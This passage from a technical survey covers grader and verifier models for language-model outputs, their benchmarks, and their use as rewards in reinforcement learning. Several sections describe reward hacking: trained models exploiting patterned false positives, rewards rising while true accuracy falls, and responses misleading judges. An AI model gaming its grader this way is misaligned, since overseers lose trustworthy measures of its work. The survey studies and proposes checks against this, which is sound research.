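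JudgeLM gives its scores before its reasons, so the reasons can't influence the scores, but users can leave them out. Leaving them out cut the time for judging 5,000 pairs from 50 minutes to 3. When Zhu and colleagues put the reasons first in the smallest model, its agreement with GPT-4 barely changed (75.5% against 75.9%). This fits later evidence that a short explanation does little for accuracy.

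The training data included copies of the training pairs with the two answers swapped, to stop the model from favouring an answer because of its position. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 73.5% to 78.9%.

GPT-4 judged every pair twice, once with a reference answer and once without, and most of its scores changed. Zhu and colleagues used the two sets to test what happens when a grader meets a prompt that it hasn't trained on. The figures are agreement with GPT-4 for the smallest model, trained on 3,500 examples:

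| Training examples | Tested without a reference | Tested with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Without references | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| With references | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| Some of each | 76.9% | 80.4% |

A model trained without references gave worse verdicts when it got one, presumably because it had never learned what the reference was for. It also showed a bias towards the first answer in 29% of pairs, up from 20%. Zhu and colleagues write that the opposite mismatch also hurts, but in their table a model trained with references lost only 0.2 points when it had to work without them. Training on a mix of the two kinds of examples, which they call reference drop, worked best in both cases.

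The largest JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 on about 89% of pairs. A model can more easily agree with the source of its training labels than with an independent person, so it is misleading to compare this figure, as Zhu and colleagues do, with the agreement between people on MT-Bench, which was at most 82%. On a separate test with human labels, the same JudgeLM agreed with people 75.2% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them 66.5% of the time, according to an earlier study, so JudgeLM may have been a better grader than GPT-4. This is possible if some of GPT-4's errors were random, since a model trained on thousands of its judgements would learn the general pattern rather than the individual errors.

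JudgeLM was much worse at marking answers right or wrong. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested it on an ordinary mix of responses with reference answers. The largest version got 51.8% of the verdicts right, compared with 96.4% for GPT-4o. JudgeLM is old and was trained to score chatbot answers, not to decide whether they matched a reference answer.

### Rewarding right verdicts

Imitation usually ties a grader to the quality of the model it copies. Reinforcement learning loosens that tie, because the reward can come from an answer key. Zhou and colleagues used this reward for the Libra graders:

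$$\text{reward} = \mathbf{1}[\text{verdict is right}] - \max\left(\frac{\ell - \ell_{\text{exp}}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\text{exp}}},\, 0\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the judgement, $\ell_{\text{exp}}$ the expected length and $\ell_{\max}$ the limit. With an expected length of 8,000 tokens and a limit of 16,000, a correct verdict earns 1 if the judgement is 8,000 tokens or shorter, and 0.5 if it is 12,000 tokens long. The penalty discourages the model from reasoning longer than necessary.

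A maths grader with 32 billion parameters was first trained on DeepSeek-R1's judgements and worked solutions. This gave an accuracy of about 77% on Libra Bench, slightly below DeepSeek-R1's 78.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised the grader's accuracy to 81.7%. Reinforcement learning without the first stage reached only 68.9%.

Libra's maths grader outperformed DeepSeek-R1 only because it rejected more wrong answers. It rejected 74.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 67.3% for DeepSeek-R1, but accepted slightly fewer of the correct ones (88.9% against 90.5%).

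A second Libra grader was also trained on preference pairs. It scored 77.3% at picking the correct response from a pair, on a benchmark where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68.4%. At predicting which response people had preferred, it scored 66.5%, and GPT-4o scored 67.7%. Learning to reason about correctness apparently didn't help it predict people's preferences, though these may be too inconsistent for any grader to do much better.

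Similar training can also help when the grader has a reference answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that models scored higher in maths when their rewards came from a Qwen3-32B verifier trained by reinforcement learning than when they came from the same verifier model with only a prompt.

### xVerify

Chen and colleagues built xVerify for the narrower job of comparing a response with a reference. They collected 191,600 responses from 19 models on 24 benchmarks and selected about 37,000 for training. Their labelling process was similar to xFinder's. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, and people checked the maths problems and the disagreements.

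The researchers then varied the data by replacing option letters with numerals, rewriting each maths answer in three to five equivalent forms, and applying more than a thousand patterns to the sentence that states the answer. This teaches the model that "The answer is B" and "The most appropriate answer is B" mean the same thing.

The smallest xVerify, with 0.5 billion parameters, got 96.9% of verdicts right on the main test, about the same as GPT-4o. On benchmarks absent from the training data, it got 95.5% right and GPT-4o got 96.2%. A test made of harder cases gave a very different impression from these results, which made comparing answers with a reference look nearly solved in early 2025.

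### How CompassVerifier learned from disputes

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, wanted to find the responses on which graders go wrong. They reduced a very large collection in stages:

1. They collected 1,325,293 responses from 53 models, covering knowledge, maths, science and general reasoning.
2. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave a verdict on each response without reasoning. On some maths benchmarks, the rule-based Math-Verify voted too. The researchers removed every case on which the voters agreed.
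3. DeepSeek-V3 judged the remaining cases several times with different prompts, reasoning step by step. Where its verdicts agreed, the case went into the training data.
4. The researchers removed duplicates, proofs, open-ended questions and questions with incomplete references. People labelled about 5,000 of the remaining disputes and wrote down their reasons.
5. Most of these responses turned out to be incorrect, which suggests that the graders had been too lenient. To balance the labels, the researchers removed incorrect responses that resembled each other.

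This left 2,817 cases, which form a test called VerifierBench. Of these, 1,092 are correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid.

Liu and colleagues added two kinds of examples to the training data. For the first, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote reference answers in up to three equivalent forms, for instance by rearranging a formula or replacing a fraction with a decimal, and an algebra program checked that they were still equal. For the second, the researchers grouped the annotators' reasons into more than 20 common error patterns and wrote templates to generate new examples of each. One pattern, as in the earlier factorising example, is accepting an equivalent formula when the question asked for a simplified one.

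They also paraphrased the grading prompts and cut off parts of the long reasoning in some responses, so that the verifier would handle unfamiliar wording and incomplete text.

The gains on VerifierBench for the version with 7 billion parameters were:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither addition | 84.0% |
| With equivalent formulas | 86.7% |
| With known error patterns | 86.4% |
| With both | 87.5% |

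The gains overlap, since they add 2.7 and 2.4 points separately but 3.5 points together. Both are small compared with the effect of the basic training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same family and size without that training, scored 57.9%.

### The "invalid" label

VerifierBench has a third label, "invalid", for cases in which both "correct" and "incorrect" would be misleading. It covers responses that break off, repeat endlessly, are garbled or say they need internet access, as well as cases in which the question or reference answer is defective. A response with normal reasoning but no answer is labelled incorrect.

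General models were poor at recognising invalid cases. GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.4% when Liu and colleagues counted invalid cases as incorrect, but 67.7% when they asked for all three labels (correct, incorrect and invalid). CompassVerifier-32B's accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 89.4%.

The label is useful for cleaning data, but it combines two kinds of failure that would be better recorded separately. Questions with faulty answer keys should be excluded from the score because the error is in the benchmark. Endless repetition is usually a failure of the tested model, so excluding those responses would inflate the score of a model that often fails this way.

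### Why disputed cases give low scores

The main VerifierBench results count invalid cases as incorrect. All the graders had to give a verdict without reasoning first:

| Grader | All subjects | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.9% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% | 69.4% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 79.8% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 66.6% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 85.0% | 76.3% |
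| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 79.4% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o scored 96.4% on the xVerify test but 76.4% on Liu and colleagues' benchmark, and the smallest xVerify model dropped by a similar amount. The scores fell because Liu and colleagues had removed the easy cases, which both models would have graded correctly nearly every time. Suppose 95% of responses are easy, and a grader is right on about 99% of those but only about 76% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 98%. GPT-4o's 76.4% is therefore far below the share of verdicts it would get right on an ordinary exam.

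The selection especially lowers the scores of the models whose votes it used. If three graders disagree, at least one must be wrong, so their average accuracy on disputed cases can't exceed two thirds. The three Qwen2.5 models that voted in the first stage averaged 59.7% on VerifierBench, while a program that marked every response incorrect would get about 61%. These scores are weak evidence of how well the Qwen models grade in general.

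Removing the cases on which all the graders agreed also removes those on which they all made the same mistake, so VerifierBench can't measure how common such shared mistakes are. It is good for telling strong verifiers apart, but it gives a poor estimate of how often any of them is wrong.

CompassVerifier had another advantage, because its training data came from the same collection as the test data and reflected the same annotators' reasoning. On the hard part of VerifyBench, a benchmark from a different team, CompassVerifier-32B scored 89.7% and DeepSeek-V3 81.8%. Its lead was still substantial, but it shrank from about 12 points to 8.

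*AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4-Mini, given only a prompt, scored 90.8% on VerifierBench, level with CompassVerifier-32B. The specialised SCI-Verifier-8B reached 93.0%. A small trained verifier may still be cheaper for grading millions of responses, but training is no longer necessary to match CompassVerifier's 2025 accuracy.

### Verifiers that calculate

Suppose a physics problem asks for the speed of a stone that has fallen 20 metres. The reference answer is $\sqrt{2 \cdot 9.81 \cdot 20}$ metres per second, and a response gives 71.3 kilometres per hour. These match, but a verifier has to take a square root and convert the units to check. A language model that does this without a calculator may make a mistake. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) sorted about 63,000 cases on which verifiers had disagreed and found that wrong calculations were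 the most common type of error, at 25%.

They gave a model with 4 billion parameters a Python interpreter and a unit converter. It first trained on 29,339 short examples in which using a tool had led to the right verdict. Without this stage, the model made faulty calls and got stuck in loops. Reinforcement learning followed, with these rewards:

| | Used a tool | Used no tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1.5 | 1 |
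| Wrong verdict | 0 | −0.5 |

The rewards favour a tool call even when the case doesn't need one, so they could teach the model to make pointless calls. This doesn't seem to have become a serious problem, because the finished verifier wrote an average of 95 tokens per verdict, far fewer than the other verifiers that wrote out their reasoning. Its accuracy on cases where it used a tool rose from 76.9% to 90.0% during reinforcement learning.

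The results on three benchmarks were:

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench, hard part | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| o3 | 96.1% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| CoSineVerifier, 32 billion parameters, no tools | 95.7% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| CoSineVerifier, 4 billion parameters, with tools | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% |

The small model with tools beat the much larger one without them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because only the small model was trained with reinforcement learning. But the lead was largest on science questions, where calculation probably matters most.

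Zhao and colleagues move even more of the work into code. Their system, AutoVerifier, grades 5,000 labelled examples, groups its recurring errors, and has GPT-5.5 propose a rule for each group. One rule accepts "6.79" when the reference is "6.79Nm" and the question already specifies newton metres. Each rule returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", and is added to the system only if it causes no new errors on the 5,000 examples. When all the rules abstain, the case goes to GPT-5.4-Mini.

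The rules decided 32% of the cases in four benchmarks and raised average accuracy from 91.3% to 93.1%. Unlike the behaviour a trained model learns, the rules can be inspected, and a developer can delete a bad one. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) similarly learns sets of one to six short programs from labelled outputs.

### What graders inherit from their data

Random errors in the training labels may do a grader little harm, as JudgeLM suggests, but the grader will learn errors that follow a pattern. For example, if the labelling model always rejects answers without units, the grader will learn to reject them too, and a test labelled by the same model will count those rejections as correct.

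Human checks often miss such patterns because people look only at disagreements. In the xVerify training data, people saw the non-maths responses only if GPT-4o gave different labels under two prompts, so any mistake it made under both stayed in. For CoSineVerifier, Feng and colleagues used labels from three models and asked o3 about the cases with the most disagreement. The three models all belong to the Qwen family or derive from it, so they probably share some mistakes.

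The problem is worse if nobody checks the grader against human judgements. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a grader trained on about 98,000 labelled pairs of responses in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. Its developers compared it only with another model's labels, and they state that they haven't validated it against speakers' preferences. The grader could therefore be reproducing the other model's preferences, which may differ from those of speakers.

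Human labels reflect the raters' tastes. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on which response the rater preferred, not on the reason. If raters tend to choose longer answers, a model can lower its loss by scoring longer answers higher, whether or not the raters valued length itself.

Correctness labels involve judgement too. Zhao and colleagues point out that 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π are different answers in an exact calculation, but may be the same in an applied problem where rounding is standard. Under the annotation rules for CompassVerifier, a response is incorrect if it gives more decimal places than the reference answer but doesn't round to it. Such a response would usually be correct under the 1% tolerance that Chandak and colleagues used. Both rules are reasonable, but a verifier trained on one will look inaccurate on a test that follows the other.

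Such differences may explain most of the errors that remain. Zhao and colleagues read 80 cases where AutoVerifier's verdict still differed from the benchmark label, and attributed 53 to ambiguity or problems with the labels and 27 to the verifier. Training a verifier to score higher on these benchmarks may mostly teach it the annotators' conventions.

A trained grader can also depend on the exact prompt it trained with. xVerify stopped following the instructions when Liu and colleagues replaced its usual prompt with the one supplied with VerifyBench. CompassVerifier-32B, which had trained on many rewordings, dropped from 89.7% to 86.8%. General models can also be sensitive to the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 78.5% to below 64% with the same change.

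Graders that reason can also be cut off by a length limit before they reach a verdict. The Indic grader's developers advise checking how often a grader finishes and returns a readable verdict before trusting its score, and checking again at the length limit that training will use.

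## Using a grader's verdicts to train other models

When a verifier marks an exam, its mistakes distort the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train reasoning models, its verdicts are the reward. The model writes several responses to a problem with a known answer, the verifier gives each one a 1 or a 0, and training makes responses like the accepted ones more likely. As the model's writing changes, the verifier soon has to mark responses unlike those it was tested on. Over thousands of rounds, the model adapts to the verifier's errors as well as to the problems.

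### What the reward measures

Let $p$ be the chance that a response is correct, $s$ the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong responses that it accepts. A response can earn a reward by being correct and accepted, with probability $ps$, or by being wrong and accepted, with probability $(1-p)f$. The expected reward is the sum:

$$E[r] = ps + (1-p)f = f + (s-f)p$$

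The expected reward equals the accuracy if the verifier is perfect ($s = 1$ and $f = 0$). Otherwise, the expected reward is $f$ at zero accuracy and rises by only $s - f$ for each unit of accuracy.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors. In one of them, by Cai and colleagues, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers to competition problems and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Suppose that training raises a model's accuracy from 40% to 50%:

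| Verifier | $s$ | $f$ | Reward at 40% | Reward at 50% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Rules | 0.896 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.448 | 0.090 |
| Language model | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.050 |

The language model gives higher rewards, but they rise only half as much as they should when the answers improve.

The gain matters more than the level because the usual training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each response's reward with the average for the same problem, so the constant $f$ cancels out. If the verifier accepts three of eight responses, the average is 0.375, so an accepted response counts as +0.625 and a rejected one as −0.375. GRPO normally also divides by the standard deviation, so $s - f$ is only a rough guide to the speed of learning. If the verifier accepts all eight responses or none, every difference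 is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Models can tolerate a lot of random error. Lv and colleagues, whose study Gupta and Joshi include, reversed the rewards on 40% of problems, which makes $s$ 0.6 and $f$ 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were right. With half the rewards reversed, $s$ equals $f$, and the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, which the formula doesn't explain.

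### When errors follow a pattern

The formula treats $s$ and $f$ as constants. This is reasonable if the grader's errors are random, because the model can then raise its expected reward only by being correct more often. If the errors depend on wording or format, the model can also raise its reward by changing how it writes, so training can produce wrong answers that the grader marks correct.

Suppose 2% of wrong responses initially have a certain feature, and a verifier accepts all of these but only 1% of other wrong responses. Then $f$, the share of wrong responses it accepts, is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%, which would look excellent in a test. If training leads every response to have the feature, $f$ rises to 1 and every response earns the full reward, whether or not it is correct. A verifier that accepted 30% of wrong responses at random would look ten times worse in the same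 test. But if it also accepted all correct responses ($s = 1$), $s - f$ would stay at 0.7 throughout training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how grading errors affect training by deliberately adding them to an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with the exact checker raised two small models from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random errors mostly only slowed learning, and so did rejecting correct answers because of their format. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every response in English, and a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then got better at arithmetic.

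False positives that followed a pattern did far more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, it was passing nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any response containing a chosen word, the result depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 64.3% for a word that tended to accompany sound working and 0.6% for one that tended to accompany bad working, compared with 85.6% for the exact checker.

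So it is mainly false positives that become worse when they depend on wording. A model can often avoid a patterned false negative by giving the same correct answer in another form. (This isn't always possible. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't learn that subject from its rewards.)

The error rate before training didn't predict the outcome either. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of close answers the checker accepted by allowing errors only above the true value or only below it. This lowered the initial false positive rate but made the final results worse, apparently because it taught the models to overestimate or underestimate. The experiment used small models, one arithmetic task and errors chosen by the researchers, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

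### Rules, models and both together

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared real verifiers, first on fixed responses and then in training. They collected 8,000 responses to maths problems and had GPT-4o label them. Its labels agreed closely (a kappa of 0.93) with those of two people on a sample of 1,000, which also included some science questions.

Three rule-based verifiers, tested on responses from the strongest model, were almost never wrong when they accepted an answer, but they rejected many correct ones. The simplest, which mostly compares strings, missed 14% of correct answers on average, matching the paper's headline figure for rules. The other two parse formulas and missed only 7% or 8%. On general science questions, though, the three missed between 42% and 65%. The rules also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems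 with more complicated answers.

Language models recognised many of the correct responses that rule-based verifiers had rejected. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid verifier, in which rules mark every response and a language model rechecks only the rejections. On one dataset, the rules accepted 93.5% of the correct responses and a small model recognised half of the remaining 6.5%, for a total of about 96.8%.

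They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with different verifiers. The maths columns give the average score on six tests, and the science column the score on GPQA-Diamond:

| Verifier used in training | Maths, DeepScaleR problems | Maths, Skywork problems | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then an ordinary small model | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
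| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then the researchers' fine-tuned verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Training with a hybrid of the rules and an ordinary model scored 2.3 points higher than training with the rules alone and took about 26% longer. Fine-tuning the same small model on verification raised the share it recognised of correct responses that the rules had rejected from 49% to 62%, with fewer false positives. But after about 450 steps of training on the DeepScaleR problems with this fine-tuned verifier, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks for the model being trained fell. On science, the trained model ended up slightly worse than before training.

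The result shows that a verifier can score higher on a fixed test and still become a worse source of rewards. Fine-tuning isn't always harmful, though, since general-verifier is also fine-tuned and did well here.

Huang and colleagues advise using rules alone where the rules accept nearly all correct answers, and a hybrid elsewhere. The hybrid can only reduce false negatives, because its language model can overturn the rules' rejections but not their acceptances. It therefore accepts at least as many wrong answers as the rules do. The run that failed also used a hybrid, so the researchers also recommend verifiers that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning. When the hybrid used one of these, xVerify-3B, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's marks. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run.

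### How much correcting false negatives helps

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured false negatives on a larger scale. The researchers had a model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 maths problems. Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 responses that had an answer in the required format. Two language models both judged 87,000 of these (38.5%) to be correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and found that the models had misjudged one.

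The false negatives made up 38% of the rejected responses and less than 9% of the roughly one million responses in total. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes them as more than 38% of all responses.

Correct responses marked wrong were more common in a training run on difficult problems, at about 20% of responses. Early in that run, Prime Verifier rejected every response to half of the problems, while the language models rejected every response to only 35%. On the 15% of problems that account for the difference, the model being trained had found a correct answer at least once but learned nothing from it, because GRPO received only zero rewards.

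TinyV is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks the rejections, much like the hybrid above, and adds about 6% to the training time. Xu and colleagues trained two models with and without it:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
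| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions the researchers chose because their answers are hard to verify. They also trained on problems where they had already found false negatives. The gain on ordinary problems is probably smaller, although Prime Verifier marked the other three tests and may have missed some correct answers there.

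### Verifiers for complicated answers

Rule-based verifiers have the most trouble with answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (March 2026) compares verifiers on such answers. It starts from 200 cases in which OpenAI's o3 and the rule-based math-verify disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. Two people judged each case, and the test uses the 168 on which they agreed. The paper mentions 13 model verifiers and lists results for nine. The best, GPT-OSS-120B, got 95.2% right, o3 got 94.0% and math-verify got 6.0%.

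Math-verify scored 6.0% on a test made up only of cases where it and o3 disagreed, so the figure isn't its usual accuracy. Exactly one of the two was right in each case, so their scores had to add up to 100%. The test shows that o3 is usually right when they disagree, but not how often they disagree.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three of the verifiers. They used DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers or simple expressions, and their own Principia Collection, where every answer is a more complicated object. The last two columns give the average over several maths and science tests, on which the model scored 13.3 before training:

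| Verifier | Right on the 168 cases | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 6.0% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier | 82.7% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered for simple answers but mattered enormously for complicated ones. (GPT-OSS-120B may have had a small advantage on Principia, because it also wrote the reference answers.)

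Surprisingly, general-verifier easily beat math-verify on the 168 cases, but training with it left the model worse than it started. The researchers conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can ruin training. That can't be the whole explanation, because models tolerate a good deal of random error. On the 168 cases, general-verifier accepted about 93% of the matching answers and 15% of the others. If those rates had stayed constant, the model should have improved. The verifier's false positives may have multiplied during training, as they did with the fine-tuned verifier of Huang and colleagues.

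But rates from disputed cases are a poor basis for predictions. Math-verify accepted 5 of the 75 matching answers and 88 of the 93 that didn't match. If those were its normal rates, $s - f$ would be about −0.9 and training would have made the model worse. Instead, the model improved a little.

Liu and colleagues also tested CompassVerifier, the verifier they had trained on disputed cases, as a source of rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it on MATH-500 and on two years of AIME, a difficult American competition:

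| Source of rewards | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Math-Verify | 63.1 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with a prompt | 81.6 | 19.6 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-14B with a prompt | 81.2 | 19.8 | 16.6 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 83.3 | 21.2 | 17.2 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 82.2 | 21.2 | 17.3 |

As a source of training rewards, CompassVerifier did much better than rule-based grading but only slightly better than general-purpose models prompted to grade. On VerifierBench, by contrast, CompassVerifier-32B beat Qwen2.5-32B by 27 points. Most responses in training are probably easier to grade than the disputed cases in VerifierBench, so the extra accuracy seldom changes a reward.

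The 20-point gap between Math-Verify and the others on MATH-500 is far larger than the gains from adding a model in the studies by Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues. Failures to extract answers may explain part of the gap, since a model that hasn't learned the expected format may get no reward for a correct answer.

### Checking the reward during training

A rising reward can mean that $p$ is rising or that $f$ is, and the reward alone can't distinguish them. Huang and colleagues could tell because GPT-4o, whose verdicts played no part in the training, marked responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. With such a held-out grader, the formula gives an estimate of $f$:

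$$f = \frac{E[r] - sp}{1 - p}$$

Suppose the held-out grader marks 50% of answers correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers ($s = 0.95$). An average reward of 0.55 then implies that the verifier also accepts 15% of wrong answers. If the reward rises to 0.90 while accuracy stays at 50%, the verifier is accepting 85% of wrong answers, and training should stop.

The held-out grader can fail too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, another study that Gupta and Joshi review, found that a trained model's responses also misled the stronger judge meant to provide the true score. People therefore need to read some of the responses, especially accepted ones from late in training. If they read 200 randomly chosen accepted responses and find no wrong ones, probably fewer than 1.5% of all accepted responses are wrong. Checking that people agreed with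 the grader before training is not enough, because training changes the responses.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of the grader's error rates on the trained model's own responses, at the start and end of training. They cite a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of the wrong responses from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. They also recommend reporting results for the final checkpoint as well as the best one. The model trained with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier scored 55.6 at its best checkpoint, then got much worse.

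An accurate but expensive verifier can also replace the grader for some of the training steps. In the arithmetic experiment, using the exact checker at every tenth step was mostly enough to get the models past a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

Even an increase in true accuracy doesn't prove that the verifier was good. In *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 when trained with correct ones. Random rewards accept right and wrong answers at the same rate ($s = f$), so the model should have learned nothing from them. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but memorization is one possibility. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B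 did so for 3.8%.

This matters for all the comparisons of real verifiers above, because they all trained Qwen models, as did 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model. A run with random rewards and a second family of models would show how much of each improvement came from the verifier.

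## Checking graders against people and correcting their scores

Before a grader replaces people, somebody has to compare its verdicts with theirs on the task it will do. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, did this for a benchmark on Korean fire-safety law. Members of the public had asked the questions, and the National Fire Agency had answered them. GPT-4o wrote its own answers and then graded them against the official ones. Two of the researchers also marked the answers, with the official answer and the relevant law in front of them:

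| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

GPT-4o agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.74. The two researchers had a kappa of 0.88 with each other, so either one was a better substitute for the other than GPT-4o was.

The grader may still be good enough for accepting answers. Only about 1.4% of the answers it accepted were wrong, but 28% of those it rejected were correct. A team could trust the acceptances and have people recheck only the rejections, so nobody would have to read the other 62% of the answers.

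### How much agreement is enough

DeShong and colleagues propose keeping a grader if its agreement with experts can't be distinguished from the experts' agreement with each other. The experts would mark independently, without seeing the grader's scores. The standard is sensible, but a small sample makes it too easy to pass. If a grader agrees with an expert on 40 of 50 answers, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate runs from about 69% to 91%, so the test might not distinguish it from a second expert who agrees 90% of the time. It is safer to set an acceptable shortfall in advance, say five percentage points, and keep the grader only if the data rule out a larger one.

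Disagreement between people also limits what a grader's agreement with them can show. Han and colleagues found that 4 of their 54 graders agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. The best had a kappa of 0.813, compared with 0.801 between people. Han and colleagues call these graders "super-consistent" and note that they could be either more reliable or oversimplifying their judgements.

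Suppose, as in the simple model from the discussion of human simulators, that every item has one right label and judges err independently. If two equally good people have a kappa of 0.80 with each other, a grader that was always right would have a kappa of only $\sqrt{0.80} \approx 0.89$ with each of them, because they are sometimes wrong. A grader with a kappa of 0.81 with each of them would be about as accurate as one person. On a task where people's kappa with each other is 0.27, a perfect grader would reach only about 0.52 with each person, and nobody could tell from that number that it was perfect.

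If people share a misconception, the model no longer holds, and a grader that copies the misconception will look better than one that is right. Having people discuss their disagreements, or check the facts as Feng and colleagues' annotators did, gives a better standard than collecting more votes.

Correlation is a weaker test than agreement. A grader that always scores 0.3 points below people can correlate with them almost perfectly while rarely giving the same score. Of the 54 graders, 36 passed Han and colleagues' correlation test, and only 27 of those also passed their agreement test.

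### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

A grader that passes on one task may fail on another. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models. They used three benchmarks of paired responses: MT-Bench, where people had said which answer they preferred; JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, which pairs a chosen response with a rejected one. These are some of the results:

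| Grader | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was between 33 and 41 points below raw agreement for every grader. Chance probably explains only part of this gap. Even if chance agreement is one third, as Norman and colleagues assume, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, not 0.51. Much of the rest probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out and kappa apparently includes. Disagreement about ties matters if a developer wants to know whether a new model is any better than the old one, but much less if the only question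 is which of two clearly different answers people would prefer.

The rankings also changed a lot between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th to 20th, and MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. The paper's abstract gives the largest move as 14 places, but its full table shows that Llama 3.3 70B moved 15.

Some of this movement is noise, because all 21 graders had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, so a tiny difference could move a grader several places. The fall in Llama's kappa from 0.47 to 0.28 is harder to explain as noise. Predicting which answer people like is a different skill from recognising which answer is correct, and MT-Bench would have been a poor guide for choosing a grader for maths or code.

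The study switched off or limited reasoning in models that reason before they answer. Those models might do better on JudgeBench with full reasoning, as reasoning graders did on hard maths.

### Position bias

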